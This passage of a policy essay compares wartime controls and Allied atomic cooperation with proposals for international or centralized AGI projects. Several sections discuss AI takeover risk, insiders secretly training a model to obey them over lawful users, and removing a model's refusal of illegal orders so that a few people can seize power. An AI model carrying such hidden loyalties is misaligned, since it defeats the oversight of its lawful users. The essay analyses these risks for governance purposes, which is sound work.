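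British officials considered building a bomb alone. They estimated that this would take 20,000 workers and 500,000 tons of steel, and would probably come too late for the war in Europe. Churchill appealed to Roosevelt instead, and by then Bush and Conant had also decided that a few British scientists would be useful. The two leaders signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) on August 19. Its main terms were:

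- Neither country would use the bomb against the other, or against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to a third country without the other's consent.
- The American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain received after the war.
- A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the program and divide scarce materials.

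Scientists working on the same problem could exchange information freely, but the committee had to approve arrangements for sharing the design and operation of large plants. General Groves used this exception to keep the British almost entirely out of the plutonium works at Hanford. Conant had thought that Britain had little to offer, but British scientists made major contributions to the bomb at Los Alamos. His worry about secrecy was justified, because one of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, was a spy.

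The promise on consent held during the war. *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) recounts that Britain, like the United States, formally authorized the atomic bombing of Japan. But the two governments agreed on the bombing, so the promise never had to stop either of them from using the bomb.

### Why the promise did not bind Congress

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill also agreed that full military and commercial cooperation would continue after Japan's defeat until both countries chose to end it. Roosevelt told almost nobody, and after he died American officials could not find an authenticated copy of the agreement. Churchill sent Stimson a photograph of the British copy in July 1945 (*Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*). The American copy eventually turned up in the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because whoever filed it mistook "Tube Alloys", the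 British code name for the bomb project, for naval equipment.

That November, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a statement in favor of "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a memorandum by the American official Arneson, describes how they disagreed about what it meant. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, thought it covered help with building plutonium plants, especially since Britain had given up its own program during the war. Truman replied that he had meant only basic science. Another difficulty was that a revised atomic agreement would have become public, because the United Nations Charter required members to register new agreements.

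Congress settled the question with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946. The Act put the American program under a civilian commission and made it a crime to pass on "restricted data", even to an ally. The most serious offenses carried the death penalty. Congress passed the Act without knowing about the Quebec Agreement. Its atomic energy committee first heard of the agreement in May 1947, and members were angry that Britain could veto the use of an American weapon.

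Roosevelt had made these promises on his own authority, without asking the Senate to ratify a treaty. Congress can override even a ratified treaty with a later statute, though the other country may then accuse the United States of breaking its word. A treaty would still have helped Britain, because senators would have known if they were breaking a promise. But ratifying one would have meant telling dozens of politicians about the bomb during the war.

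From July 1946 Britain and the United States split new uranium ore equally, and Britain soon had far more than it needed while the American program was running short. In January 1948 they replaced the Quebec Agreement with an arrangement that gave the United States most of the ore. Britain lost its veto and got limited exchanges of information in nine areas.

By then the British government had secretly decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had developed a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Sputnik satellites had alarmed Washington. The Americans shared much more because of what Britain could offer at the time (scientists in 1943, uranium in 1947 and weapons in 1958) than out of gratitude for past help.

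### The Baruch Plan

Some American scientists had worried from the beginning about shutting out the Soviet Union. In his wartime *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush warned that an Anglo-American monopoly might drive the Soviets into a secret program and lead to a clash, perhaps twenty years later. He thought it would be safer for all countries to share their scientific knowledge.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control uranium mining, enrichment and other dangerous nuclear activities, and inspect countries for secret ones. No government could veto its own punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

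The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying the weapons before they set up controls. In December a United Nations commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was useless without Soviet agreement.

Historians give several reasons for its failure. The Soviets would have had to open their country to inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs. They would also have lost their veto in an organization where the United States and its friends had a large majority. Many Americans expected their monopoly to last for years and saw little need to compromise. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the negotiations.

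Some historians think no version of the plan would have worked, because Stalin had already ordered a crash program and was determined to have a bomb. Soviet spies had made that program much easier, which reduced the value of any American offer to share knowledge. If these historians are right, the order of the steps mattered little. But if Stalin might have accepted a fairer plan, the two countries could have taken smaller steps in turn, each checking the other's compliance before going on. This approach would also suit AI better than asking a rival to stop work first and trust the leader to share later.

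### MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI

Recent proposals for international AI projects face similar problems. In the most detailed, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill proposes that a group of democracies develop AGI, and then superintelligence, under a joint treaty. Members would ban the largest training runs outside the project.

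MacAskill's main reason for a multinational project is that no single country should control superintelligence. Partners who feared American domination would insist on checks that a national project might lack. A monopoly could also slow down at dangerous moments more easily than competing companies could. He thinks a democratic coalition is more feasible than a United Nations project, though less legitimate and less likely to include China. The coalition's disadvantages include slow decisions, more places for secrets to leak, and more concentrated power than under well-regulated private development.

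The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four supply essential parts of the chip industry. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. MacAskill admits this could bring AGI sooner, but would accept that in return for more control over its development.

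His model is Intelsat, an organization that the United States and other countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members invested in the system and voted according to their shares. Comsat, an American company, managed the network and began with about 61 percent of the shares. American control decreased as the organization grew, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member's vote at 40 percent.

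Intelsat shows that a leading country will sometimes accept a limit on its power. But a satellite network needs foreign ground stations and customers, so the United States gained from each new member. An AI model can be very useful even if only one country uses it, which makes partners easier to abandon.

### Votes, weights and kill switches

The United States would own 52 percent of MacAskill's project, and the other founders would together own 15 percent. Countries that followed the rules would share another 10 percent, and new investors could buy the remaining 23. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

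The second requirement, the consent of six of the nine founders, could become the only real limit on American power. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought all of the available 23 percent, only 77 percent of the shares could carry votes, and the American share of those votes would be 52/77, or 67.5 percent, which is just over two thirds. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the requirement for the founders' consent.

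The founders would also share control of the model weights. The project would encrypt them and could use a method called secret sharing to divide the key, so that any six founders could unlock the weights but five could not. The simplest version uses a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7, and someone chooses the line:

y = 7 + 3x

Three countries each receive one point on the same line: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One country alone learns nothing, because lines through its point can cross the axis anywhere. To require six countries, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine. Real systems do this with a special kind of arithmetic on very large numbers.

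Encryption protects stored weights, but chips normally need them unencrypted to run the model. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, so a government that seized those data centers might be able to copy the weights from machines already running the model. MacAskill therefore wants the leaders of every founding country to have a kill switch for the data centers.

He doubts that the United States would accept this. In the notes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he suggests that each founder could own some of the chips and have the power to destroy only its own. That would be easier for Washington to accept, but a breakaway American project would keep all of its chips.

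Partners could also threaten to withhold supplies. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and those machines would be much harder to replace than Canadian heavy water was in 1942. But the threat would weaken once the United States had the chips it needed, whereas Britain's uranium remained valuable because the American program kept using more of it.

MacAskill has become less sure that the world needs such a project. He now thinks it less likely that AI will improve itself explosively through better software alone, and more likely that ordinary commercial pressure will make AI safe. He still wants a detailed plan ready in case governments suddenly become interested.

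### MAGIC and a CERN for AI

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a stricter monopoly. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would require cloud companies to block any training run outside MAGIC that used more than 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4's training had probably already used about twenty times that many. MAGIC's researchers would work at a very secure site in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and would build more capable models only after proving the existing ones safe.

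Any country could join the ban and share the benefits, but far fewer would take part in the most sensitive research. *Taking control* (2023) adds that MAGIC would help prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally. Neither proposal has a clear way to stop the United States from leaving. Export controls on chips would be the main penalty for countries that broke the ban, and the United States controls many of those chips. Hausenloy and colleagues also do not address how to persuade governments to agree.

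People use "CERN for AI" to mean several less restrictive ideas, from a shared European computing center to an international laboratory for AI safety. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share equipment that few could afford alone. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council, and the laboratory publishes its scientific results. Open publication would suit research on AI safety, but publishing the weights of a dangerous model would defeat much of the purpose of central control. American companies can already afford their own data centers, so the United States would have less reason to stay in a shared laboratory.

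| | Intelsat for AGI | MAGIC | CERN for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The founders, each with part of the key | MAGIC, at its own site | Depends on the version; anyone, if the laboratory publishes them |
| Who votes | Countries, mostly by investment | No voting rule yet | One vote per country, on CERN's model |
| What keeps the leader from leaving | The divided key, kill switches and chip suppliers | A neutral site and a ban on outside training | Access to shared equipment and researchers |

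The closest thing to any of these in 2026 was a declaration in Kyoto in October. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to give scientists more access to AI tools, data and computing. The signatories include six of MacAskill's nine founders, among them the United States, but the declaration does not commit them to develop AI jointly or give up control of a model.

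### The United States and China after Shenzhen

China could join MacAskill's project, but he assumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. Hausenloy and colleagues hope both countries will champion MAGIC. By December 2026 the two governments were discussing something much more modest. After a September summit, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling incidents, according to Axios.

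Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, that promise did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

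An incident channel can work without much trust, because each side gains from preventing an accident. Limits on training would need inspections and written terms, like the detailed protocols the wartime Allies used for Soviet supplies. Truman and Attlee were friendly and had signed the same short statement, but within five months they disagreed about what it meant.

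## Counting the costs, including concentrated power

Help from allies spread the burden of the war, but civilians everywhere still gave up goods, leisure and some of their freedom. They would have given up much of this under any system of control. A tank used the same amount of steel whether an official allocated the steel or the Army outbid a car maker for it. It is fair to count against central control only what it added to the burden of fighting the same war, minus what it saved.

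### Whether Americans lived better during the war

Many Americans remembered the war years as prosperous. Unemployment fell from 14.6 percent in 1940 to 1.2 percent in 1944, and by official estimates national output in 1944 was nearly twice its 1939 level. In *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992), the economist Robert Higgs argues that these figures are a poor guide to how people lived. The armed forces grew by 10.9 million while unemployment fell by 7.5 million, so conscription alone could explain the fall. Measured output rose so much because government statisticians counted every tank and shell. Excluding military spending, output was 14 percent lower in 1943 than in 1941.

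J. R. Vernon replied in 1994 that war goods were "necessary for preserving the nation" and therefore belonged in total output (quoted in the blog Facts and Other Stubborn Things, 2012). That is a good reason to count tanks as output, but consumption per person is a better measure of living standards because it excludes goods that households could not use.

Higgs calculates it by dividing spending per person by a price index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledged that its index missed black-market prices and falling quality. Higgs therefore uses an index by Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who thought the official one was 7.7 percent too low by 1944. The figures below are rounded, with 1939 set to 100.

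| Year | Spending per person | Prices | Real consumption per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 105 | 101 | 104 |
| 1941 | 119 | 109 | 109 |
| 1943 | 142 | 140 | 102 |
| 1944 | 153 | 150 | 102 |
| 1945 | 167 | 157 | 107 |
| 1946 | 199 | 158 | 126 |

Between 1941 and 1943, consumption fell by about 6 percent and private investment by 64 percent. The average week in manufacturing rose from 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944. Higgs admits that it is risky to apply a price index for the whole economy to consumer goods. He thinks the index still understates the rise in consumer prices, because weapons prices rose less than civilian ones.

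In *Guns and Ice Cream*, the economist J. W. Mason uses Rockoff's research to defend the more optimistic view of civilian living standards. By official figures, civilian consumption per person was 5 percent higher in 1944 than in 1940. Although meat and shoes were rationed, civilians ate 154 pounds of meat each in 1944, up from 142, and bought more shoes than before the war. They ate less butter but more ice cream. The richest tenth's share of income fell from 45 percent to 33 percent between 1940 and 1945, so most people probably did better than the average suggests.

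Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of starting year and price index. Consumption grew quickly in 1941, so 1944 looks better next to 1940 than next to 1941. According to Higgs, Mills and Rockoff (1987), in *Compliance with Price Controls in the United States and the United Kingdom*, estimated that the official price index was 4.9 percent too low in 1944. That correction would cancel almost all of Mason's 5 percent gain, though Mason reports that Rockoff's preferred estimate still shows a modest rise. Friedman and Schwartz's larger correction turns the gain into a loss of about 2 percent. Americans in 1944 therefore probably consumed about as much as in 1940 while working considerably more.

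*The myth of wartime prosperity* (Geloso and Pender, 2023) made similar corrections for Canada, which entered the war two years earlier. By 1943 Canadians were about 10 percent poorer, according to AIER, a free-market research institute. That measure covers all nonmilitary output, including investment, so it overstates how much people's consumption fell.

Military spending displaced less civilian activity while the economy still had idle workers and factories. A VoxEU column by the economist Price Fishback cites an estimate that each dollar of government spending raised national income by $1.80 at first, but by only 88 cents once factories reached capacity in late 1941. Another estimate, for the war as a whole, is 60 cents, which means each dollar displaced 40 cents of private activity. An AI project would start with chips scarce, so it would probably displace a lot of other work from the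 beginning.

### Price controls and hidden inflation

In the spring of 1942 the Office of Price Administration froze most prices at their March levels. According to Tassava's survey of the American war economy, prices had been rising at 10.3 percent a year in the previous six months. They rose at 3.5 percent a year until the controls lapsed in June 1946, and at 28 percent a year over the next six months.

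The controls therefore only delayed some price increases. From April 1942 to the end of 1946, inflation averaged about 5.9 percent a year, still well below the rate before the freeze. This average is more reliable than the separate figures because some price increases that sellers hid during the war showed up in the index afterward. The historian Andrew Elrod notes in *Full Employment without Inflation* that even scholars who generally oppose price controls often treat this case as an exception.

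Sellers had many ways to raise prices without appearing to. Butchers added fat to hamburger, candy makers shrank their bars and used worse ingredients, and landlords stopped making repairs, according to Econlib. Shoppers spent time standing in line or hunting for a store that had what they wanted. The government charged one business in fifteen with illegal transactions and gave one in five some kind of warning, according to the Independent Institute. At various times it employed between 2,000 and 5,000 investigators.

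The controls themselves caused these problems, but without a freeze, the government would have had to raise taxes further or let prices ration food and fuel, which would have hurt poor families most. Mills and Rockoff found less evasion in Britain, where officials controlled every stage of production, limited the range of products and spent relatively more on enforcement. A government that capped only the price of renting AI chips could expect evasion like that in the United States. Cloud companies might offer slower service at the official price, or save their best chips for favored customers.

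### Deaths and injuries at work

Accidents at work killed about 18,400 Americans in 1943 and disabled 2.4 million, most of them temporarily (Max Kossoris, *Work Injuries in the United States During 1943*, 1944). Only 3,100 of the deaths were in factories. Perhaps 4,800 were on farms, though the government had little information about farm accidents.

Total injuries had already risen from 1.4 million in 1938 to 2.2 million in 1941, as people returned to work and rearmament began. Longer hours and more hiring explain much of the increase but not all of it. Higgs finds that injuries per hour in manufacturing also rose by more than 30 percent between 1940 and 1943. Rushed production, night shifts and inexperienced workers probably all contributed, and any government in a hurry to arm would have faced these dangers.

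Central direction sometimes reduced workplace injuries. Shipyards went from 33.1 disabling injuries per million hours worked in 1942 to 23.6 in 1944. *Work Injuries in the United States During 1944* (Kossoris, 1945) attributes most of the improvement to a safety campaign by the Maritime Commission, the agency that ordered the ships. Explosives plants had a rate of 5.3, about a quarter of the manufacturing average, because they took precautions that other industries did not.

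### Contracts for the largest firms

Between June and December 1940, the Army and Navy awarded more than $11 billion in prime contracts, the ones they signed directly with manufacturers. Twenty firms got 60 percent of the money and a hundred firms got 86.4 percent, according to an official history quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Neglect of small business at the start of WWII* (2020). Investigators had warned procurement officers that they were personally responsible for getting contracts completed, so large, established companies were the safer choice for their careers. TIME attributed the early concentration to the fact that few American companies knew how to make munitions.

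Senator Joseph O'Mahoney warned that sacrificing small business to the war effort would "result in total government", as *World War II and the “Crisis” of Small Business* (2011) recounts. Congress created the Smaller War Plants Corporation in 1942 to help small firms. But Heath (1972) concludes that the Roosevelt administration placated the defenders of small business while giving large companies most of the contracts and scarce materials.

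The hundred largest contractors received 67.2 percent of the value of larger contracts over the whole war, according to a Munitions Board figure in Time. This overstates their share of the work because they passed some of it on to subcontractors. Such concentration also occurred without a controlled economy. In the 1959 fiscal year, long after the War Production Board had closed, the top hundred received 73.8 percent of military contract money, according to the Department of Defense's *100 Companies*. Reichardt (1975) also found that wartime buying did not make the aircraft industry more concentrated. The preference for large suppliers seems to come more from how the military buys complex weapons than from central allocation of materials.

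### Forced labour and hunger

German and Soviet war production also depended on forced labour and extreme deprivation, so their output figures were not simply achievements of organization. By late 1944 Germany was using more than seven million foreign civilians and prisoners of war as workers, most of them brought there by force. It also worked concentration camp prisoners to death in armaments factories and underground tunnels. It fed its own population partly by taking food from occupied countries, where many people starved.

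The Soviet government made it a crime to leave a job without permission, and sent people who left war plants to labour camps. Hundreds of thousands of camp prisoners died in 1942 and 1943 alone. Many free workers lived on rations too small to keep them healthy, and collective farmers often had to survive on what they grew on small private plots.

The German and Soviet governments could commit these crimes because no court, election or independent union was able to stop them. Central planning was not the main cause, since Germany had several rival agencies and still enslaved millions of people. The German invasion caused some of the Soviet hunger by taking the country's best farmland, but a government that answered to its citizens could not have imposed as much of the remaining hardship on them.

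### Hadshar and Davidson on a single Western project

Critics of a central AI project usually consider unchecked power its most serious drawback. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh it against the possible benefits in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They compare a single project closely tied to the American government with several competing ones.

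**Racing.** A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so it could spend more time on safety. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit is real but may be small. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow several companies without merging them. Companies also have some reason to compete on safety, by looking for faults in each other's models or publishing safety research to appear more responsible.

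The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips might give the United States a longer lead and therefore more time to pause. But China might respond by merging its own labs or blockading Taiwan. The project might also be hard to stop at the crucial moment if politicians had justified it as a way to beat China.

The best reply is that regulation may come too late or fail. Hadshar and Davidson concede that such a new field is difficult to regulate well. They also accept that China may lack the chips to speed up much, in which case a merger could lengthen the American lead, although the time spent merging would offset some of the gain.

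**Security of model weights.** One project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on each, and probably the government's best protection. But it would also be a more tempting target, and foreign agencies might attack it sooner and harder. A very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralization would do more to keep weights away from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and the motive to keep trying.

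They think the government could secure several companies instead, but they admit they are not security experts. Aschenbrenner would reply that no private company has yet shown it can withstand a determined foreign government. China also already has strong reasons to steal from the leading American labs, so a merger might not increase its efforts much. Their argument about security therefore seems weaker than their argument about power.

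**Power.** Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to concentrate power in three ways:

- The project would have more resources than any separate lab, and no rival would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its abuses.
- It would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have less access to advanced AI.
- It would work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centers of power.

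At worst, a small group could use the project to seize permanent control of the country. Its members might secretly train the AI to obey them instead of its lawful users, which Hadshar and Davidson call a secret loyalty. If there were several competing labs, they would have a better chance of noticing this.

### Whether companies or the law would be a better check

A strong reply is that a few private companies also concentrate power, and nobody elected their leaders. If one company automated its research first, it might pull so far ahead that the others could no longer restrain it. Hadshar and Davidson accept that centralization matters less if power would be concentrated anyway. They suggest limiting a leading company's advantage through outside oversight and cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The government could also make the company sell rivals the weights of any model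 trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best.

Such rules would need a government willing to enforce them against very rich companies. Companies might also agree not to expose each other. But even two or three rivals provide some protection, because an employee who discovers a plot at one company can take the evidence, and the expertise to explain it, to another.

Another reply is that the law can bind a state project more tightly than a company. Most of the Constitution's protections for citizens restrict the government but not private firms. Congress can also control a project's budget, forbid it to lobby or buy media companies, and give inspectors access to its records. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a narrow state project limited to initial training and safety testing. Private companies would then adapt the models and compete to sell access.

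Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would last, since nobody has explained what would make the project obey them once it was powerful enough to ignore them. Competition is a harder constraint to escape, because companies that stop serving customers lose money. American history partly supports both sides. The Supreme Court stopped Truman from seizing the steel mills in 1952, but in 1944 it had upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Legal limits are therefore valuable but least dependable in an emergency, which is when a government would be most likely to create a central AI project.

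### A tentative verdict

Hadshar and Davidson's firmest conclusion is that it is "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad". Their best guess is that centralizing would probably be bad overall because it would concentrate power. They think how well a project is designed matters more than how many projects there are.

They say they could be wrong if, for instance, securing several companies proves impossible or someone designs reliable limits on a single project. Their verdict also depends on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, lower than many other researchers do.

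Suppose, as an invented example, that centralization cuts the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but raises the chance of a permanent human dictatorship from 2 percent to 5 percent, and that the two outcomes are equally bad.

| Chance of AI takeover with several projects | Total risk with several projects | Total risk with one project |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 + 2 = 12% | 8 + 5 = 13% |
| 40% | 40 + 2 = 42% | 32 + 5 = 37% |

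The lower estimate favors several projects, and the higher one favors a merger. Hadshar and Davidson have not done such a calculation, and nobody has good evidence for the numbers it would need.

They also reject the argument that a single project is inevitable and that people should therefore focus on designing a good one. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If training a model costs $100 billion and the market for it is worth $300 billion, two companies can split the market and both profit. The government could also meet its security needs through contracts, as it does with weapons makers.

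### The people wartime leaders needed

Roosevelt had enormous powers by 1943, but he could not use them without millions of people. The armed forces and war production took about 40 percent of the American labor force. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strikes in 1943* (1944), nearly two million workers took part in 3,752 strikes that year. Coal miners, who supplied fuel the steel mills needed, accounted for more than two thirds of the lost time. Even after Roosevelt took over the mines, he still needed the miners to dig the coal.

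In June, Congress passed a law over Roosevelt's veto that banned strikes interfering with war work unless the workers first gave 30 days' notice and held an official vote. Another 1,919 strikes took place in the following six months, only 34 of them after such a vote. That year's strikes took up only 0.15 percent of working time and did little to slow the war effort as a whole, but they forced officials to bargain with workers who could not be replaced.

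This check was never completely reliable. Hitler and Stalin needed workers too, and used terror to make them work. But terror requires guards, police and informers, and a ruler has to keep enough of them loyal. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can delay an illegal order or tell a newspaper about it.

Capable AI could weaken this check by doing the work of people who might refuse. A project whose AI systems wrote its code, ran its research and watched its staff would be much less vulnerable to a strike. If AI could also operate weapons and carry out surveillance, a leader might need the cooperation of only a few people to seize power. Wartime control of copper or steel never gave anyone this option, because turning metal into military force took millions of workers and soldiers.

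Private companies could escape the same check. In November 2023 most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless its board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just fired as chief executive, and he returned within days. The employees could force the decision because the company could not operate without them. Employees whose work AI could do would have much less influence over either a company or a government.

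People would not become unnecessary all at once, because an AI project would still depend on chip factories, power plants and technicians, many of them in other countries. Its developers could also train models to refuse clearly illegal orders, as a conscientious officer would. But whoever controlled the training could try to remove that refusal. If they succeeded, they could copy the altered model to every machine at once, whereas a general planning a coup in 1943 would have had to persuade his officers one by one.

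Congress could require several independent people to approve any change to a model's loyalties, and could let outside experts inspect the training. It would need to act while the project still depended on engineers who could refuse to work on an unlawful system.

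## Ending the controls and handing back the assets

Congress could also limit a central project's power by deciding in advance how the project will end. In 1939, Roosevelt's first mobilization board similarly recommended wartime agencies that would be "automatically demobilized when the war is over", as Moser recounts in *The Mystery of the Missing Depression* (2026). The United States ended most of its economic controls within fifteen months of Japan's surrender. But it kept control of the atomic bomb program, and in 1950 it revived some of the powers it had given up.

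### Planning for peace during the war

Officials began planning reconversion, the return of factories to civilian work, in 1943, when the armed forces were already cancelling some orders. According to Phenomenal World's *Pragmatic Prices* (2022), the boom and bust that followed the sudden end of controls after 1918 was a warning to policymakers in the Second World War.

In late 1943 James Byrnes, who ran the Office of War Mobilization, asked Bernard Baruch to study how to end the controls and hand back the assets. Baruch and his colleague John Hancock reported in February 1944, and Congress put many of their recommendations into law that year.

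The Contract Settlement Act of July 1944 protected firms whose orders were cancelled. If the Army cancelled a $10 million order after a firm had delivered $4 million of engines and spent $2 million on unfinished ones, the firm would receive $4 million for the delivered engines, $2 million for its costs and a reasonable profit on the unfinished work, but nothing for engines it had not started. The government could advance much of the money during negotiations, and it could reopen a final settlement only for fraud. Officials probably overpaid some firms as a result. But they had more than 300,000 cancelled contracts to settle, and a firm that had to wait years for its money might not have been able to convert its factory to civilian production.

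The Surplus Property Act of October 1944 covered everything the government no longer needed, from blankets to steel mills. It required officials to get a fair price, help small firms and veterans, and discourage monopoly. These aims often conflicted, because the firm that could pay the most for a plant might already dominate its industry. For the larger plants, officials had to ask the Attorney General whether a sale would harm competition.

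On the same day, another law turned Byrnes's agency into the Office of War Mobilization and Reconversion, which was set to expire in June 1947. President Truman abolished it six months early.

The laws did not specify when reconversion should start. In the summer of 1944 Donald Nelson, the chairman of the WPB, wanted to let manufacturers with idle machines and workers resume some civilian production. Military leaders feared that workers would leave the weapons plants. Some large companies also disliked the plan, because smaller rivals could take their customers while the large companies were still filling war orders. Roosevelt sent Nelson on a mission to China, and that winter's fighting in Europe ended most early reconversion.

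### How quickly the controls ended

Japan surrendered in August 1945, months earlier than most officials had expected. *Price Controls, Politics, and the Perils of Policy by Analogy* (1996) finds that the Truman administration had no detailed reconversion plans ready. Members of the administration also disagreed about whether price controls would help or hinder reconversion.

The WPB revoked some 200 of its orders within about a week. The Controlled Materials Plan ended in September, and the board closed in early November, leaving the remaining shortages to a smaller agency.

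Price controls took another year to end. Truman vetoed a bill that would have extended them in a weaker form, so they lapsed on June 30, 1946 (Henderson, 2010, *The U.S. Postwar Miracle*). In one month, food prices rose 12.9 percent and meat prices rose 29.6 percent. Congress and Truman restored the controls in July, and another meat shortage followed. Truman freed meat prices in October. On November 9, four days after his party lost both houses of Congress, he ended the remaining controls except those on rents, sugar and rice.

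Production controls were easier to remove than price controls. The government had stopped ordering weapons, which freed metal and factories for other uses, but prices would jump whenever officials lifted price controls.

Federal spending on goods and services fell from 44 percent of national output in 1944 to 8.9 percent in 1948. In the table, the first spending figure is for 1944 and the other figures in that column are for 1945.

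| | Near the end of the war | 1947 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal spending on goods and services | $96.9 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Armed forces | 12.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Military-related jobs in industry | 11.0 million | 0.8 million |
| Civilian jobs unrelated to the military | 39.1 million | 55.4 million |
| Unemployment rate | 1.9% | 3.9% |

### Why the forecast slump did not come

Many economists had expected a disaster when the war effort ended. In 1943 Paul Samuelson warned that ending it in haste would bring "the greatest period of unemployment and industrial dislocation" any economy had faced. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal predicted an "epidemic of violence". After Japan surrendered, Everett Hagen of the government's reconversion office forecast 8.1 million unemployed for early 1946. His forecast was more than 5.5 million too high, according to the Cato Institute.

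Low unemployment after the war is often explained by women leaving the labour force. Of the 4.9 million women who had started work during the war, 2.5 million left, slightly more than the total number of unemployed in 1947. If they had all kept looking for work and none had found it, unemployment would have been about 8 percent. Their departure therefore helped a good deal, though even 8 percent would have been far below the 14.6 percent of 1940. Moser considers the explanation overstated because the other 2.4 million women stayed on.

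The G.I. Bill, which paid for veterans to attend college, had a smaller effect. About 800,000 veterans were enrolled in September 1946. Without the program, they could have added at most 1.4 percentage points to the unemployment rate. The same law gave veterans $20 a week for up to a year while they looked for work, which probably raised the official unemployment figure by letting some of them search longer.

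The most popular explanation is pent-up demand, since Americans had saved a lot during the war, when they could not buy new cars or refrigerators. The best support for it is the share of income that people saved, which fell from 25.5 percent in 1944 to 9.5 percent in 1946 and 4.3 percent in 1947. Critics object that households did not spend their wartime savings, because their total holdings of cash and bank deposits kept growing through 1947. Those totals are weaker evidence, since money that one household spends ends up in someone else's account. Hagen and other forecasters did not foresee the fall in saving because they assumed that people would divide their income between spending and saving much as they had before the war.

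Consumers still did not replace all of the lost military spending. Private investment almost tripled, from $10.6 billion in 1945 to $30.6 billion in 1946. Robert Higgs thinks this happened because business owners no longer feared that the government would take over or keep controlling their property. He points out that businessmen had replaced many New Deal reformers in the war agencies, and that Truman was less hostile to business than Roosevelt had been. Moser largely agrees. Congress also repealed the wartime tax on excess profits.

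In a Fortune poll of executives in May 1944, 51 percent expected their company's prospects to be better after the war than before it, and 8.5 percent expected them to be worse. Roosevelt was still president, so Truman's arrival cannot explain their confidence. After fifteen years of depression and war, companies also had worn-out equipment to replace and customers waiting for houses and cars. Confidence probably made executives more willing to invest, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from the effect of this demand.

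The Cato Institute rejects another explanation, that a permanently larger government propped up the economy. Spending by all levels of government took 16 to 19 percent of national output just after the war, compared with 14 to 16 percent before it. That increase is too small to explain why a depression did not return.

### Selling the war plants

The law required officials to sell the war plants to private companies where possible. In *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development*, Garin and Rothbaum (2024) looked at 18 large plants that the government had sold by early 1947. The buyers paid about 40 percent of what the plants had cost to build.

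Many of the plants were bigger than any peacetime business needed and required expensive changes, so handing them over was less of a giveaway than it sounds. Ford did not want the Willow Run bomber plant, which General Motors eventually bought and used until 2010.

Such sales can change an industry, as they did in aluminum. Before the war, Alcoa was the only American company that made aluminum from ore. During the war it also ran most of the government's aluminum plants, so selling them to Alcoa would have been easiest. In 1945 a federal appeals court ruled that the company was an illegal monopoly. Officials then sold or leased many of the plants to Reynolds, which had entered the business in 1941, and to the industrialist Henry Kaiser. They also persuaded Alcoa to license important patents without charge, because a buyer would have needed them to run one of the key plants. By about 1950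 Alcoa had roughly half of the country's capacity, Reynolds 30 percent and Kaiser 20 percent.

The government kept the synthetic rubber plants much longer. Because cheap natural rubber was available again, officials feared that private owners would close plants the country might need in another war. Congress did not authorize their sale until 1953, and companies took them over in 1955. The buyers, mostly rubber, oil and chemical companies, had to keep the plants available for ten years in case of a national emergency.

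Ordnance plants had almost no civilian use. Many of them stayed in public ownership throughout the Cold War, with private contractors running them.

### What the plants did for their counties

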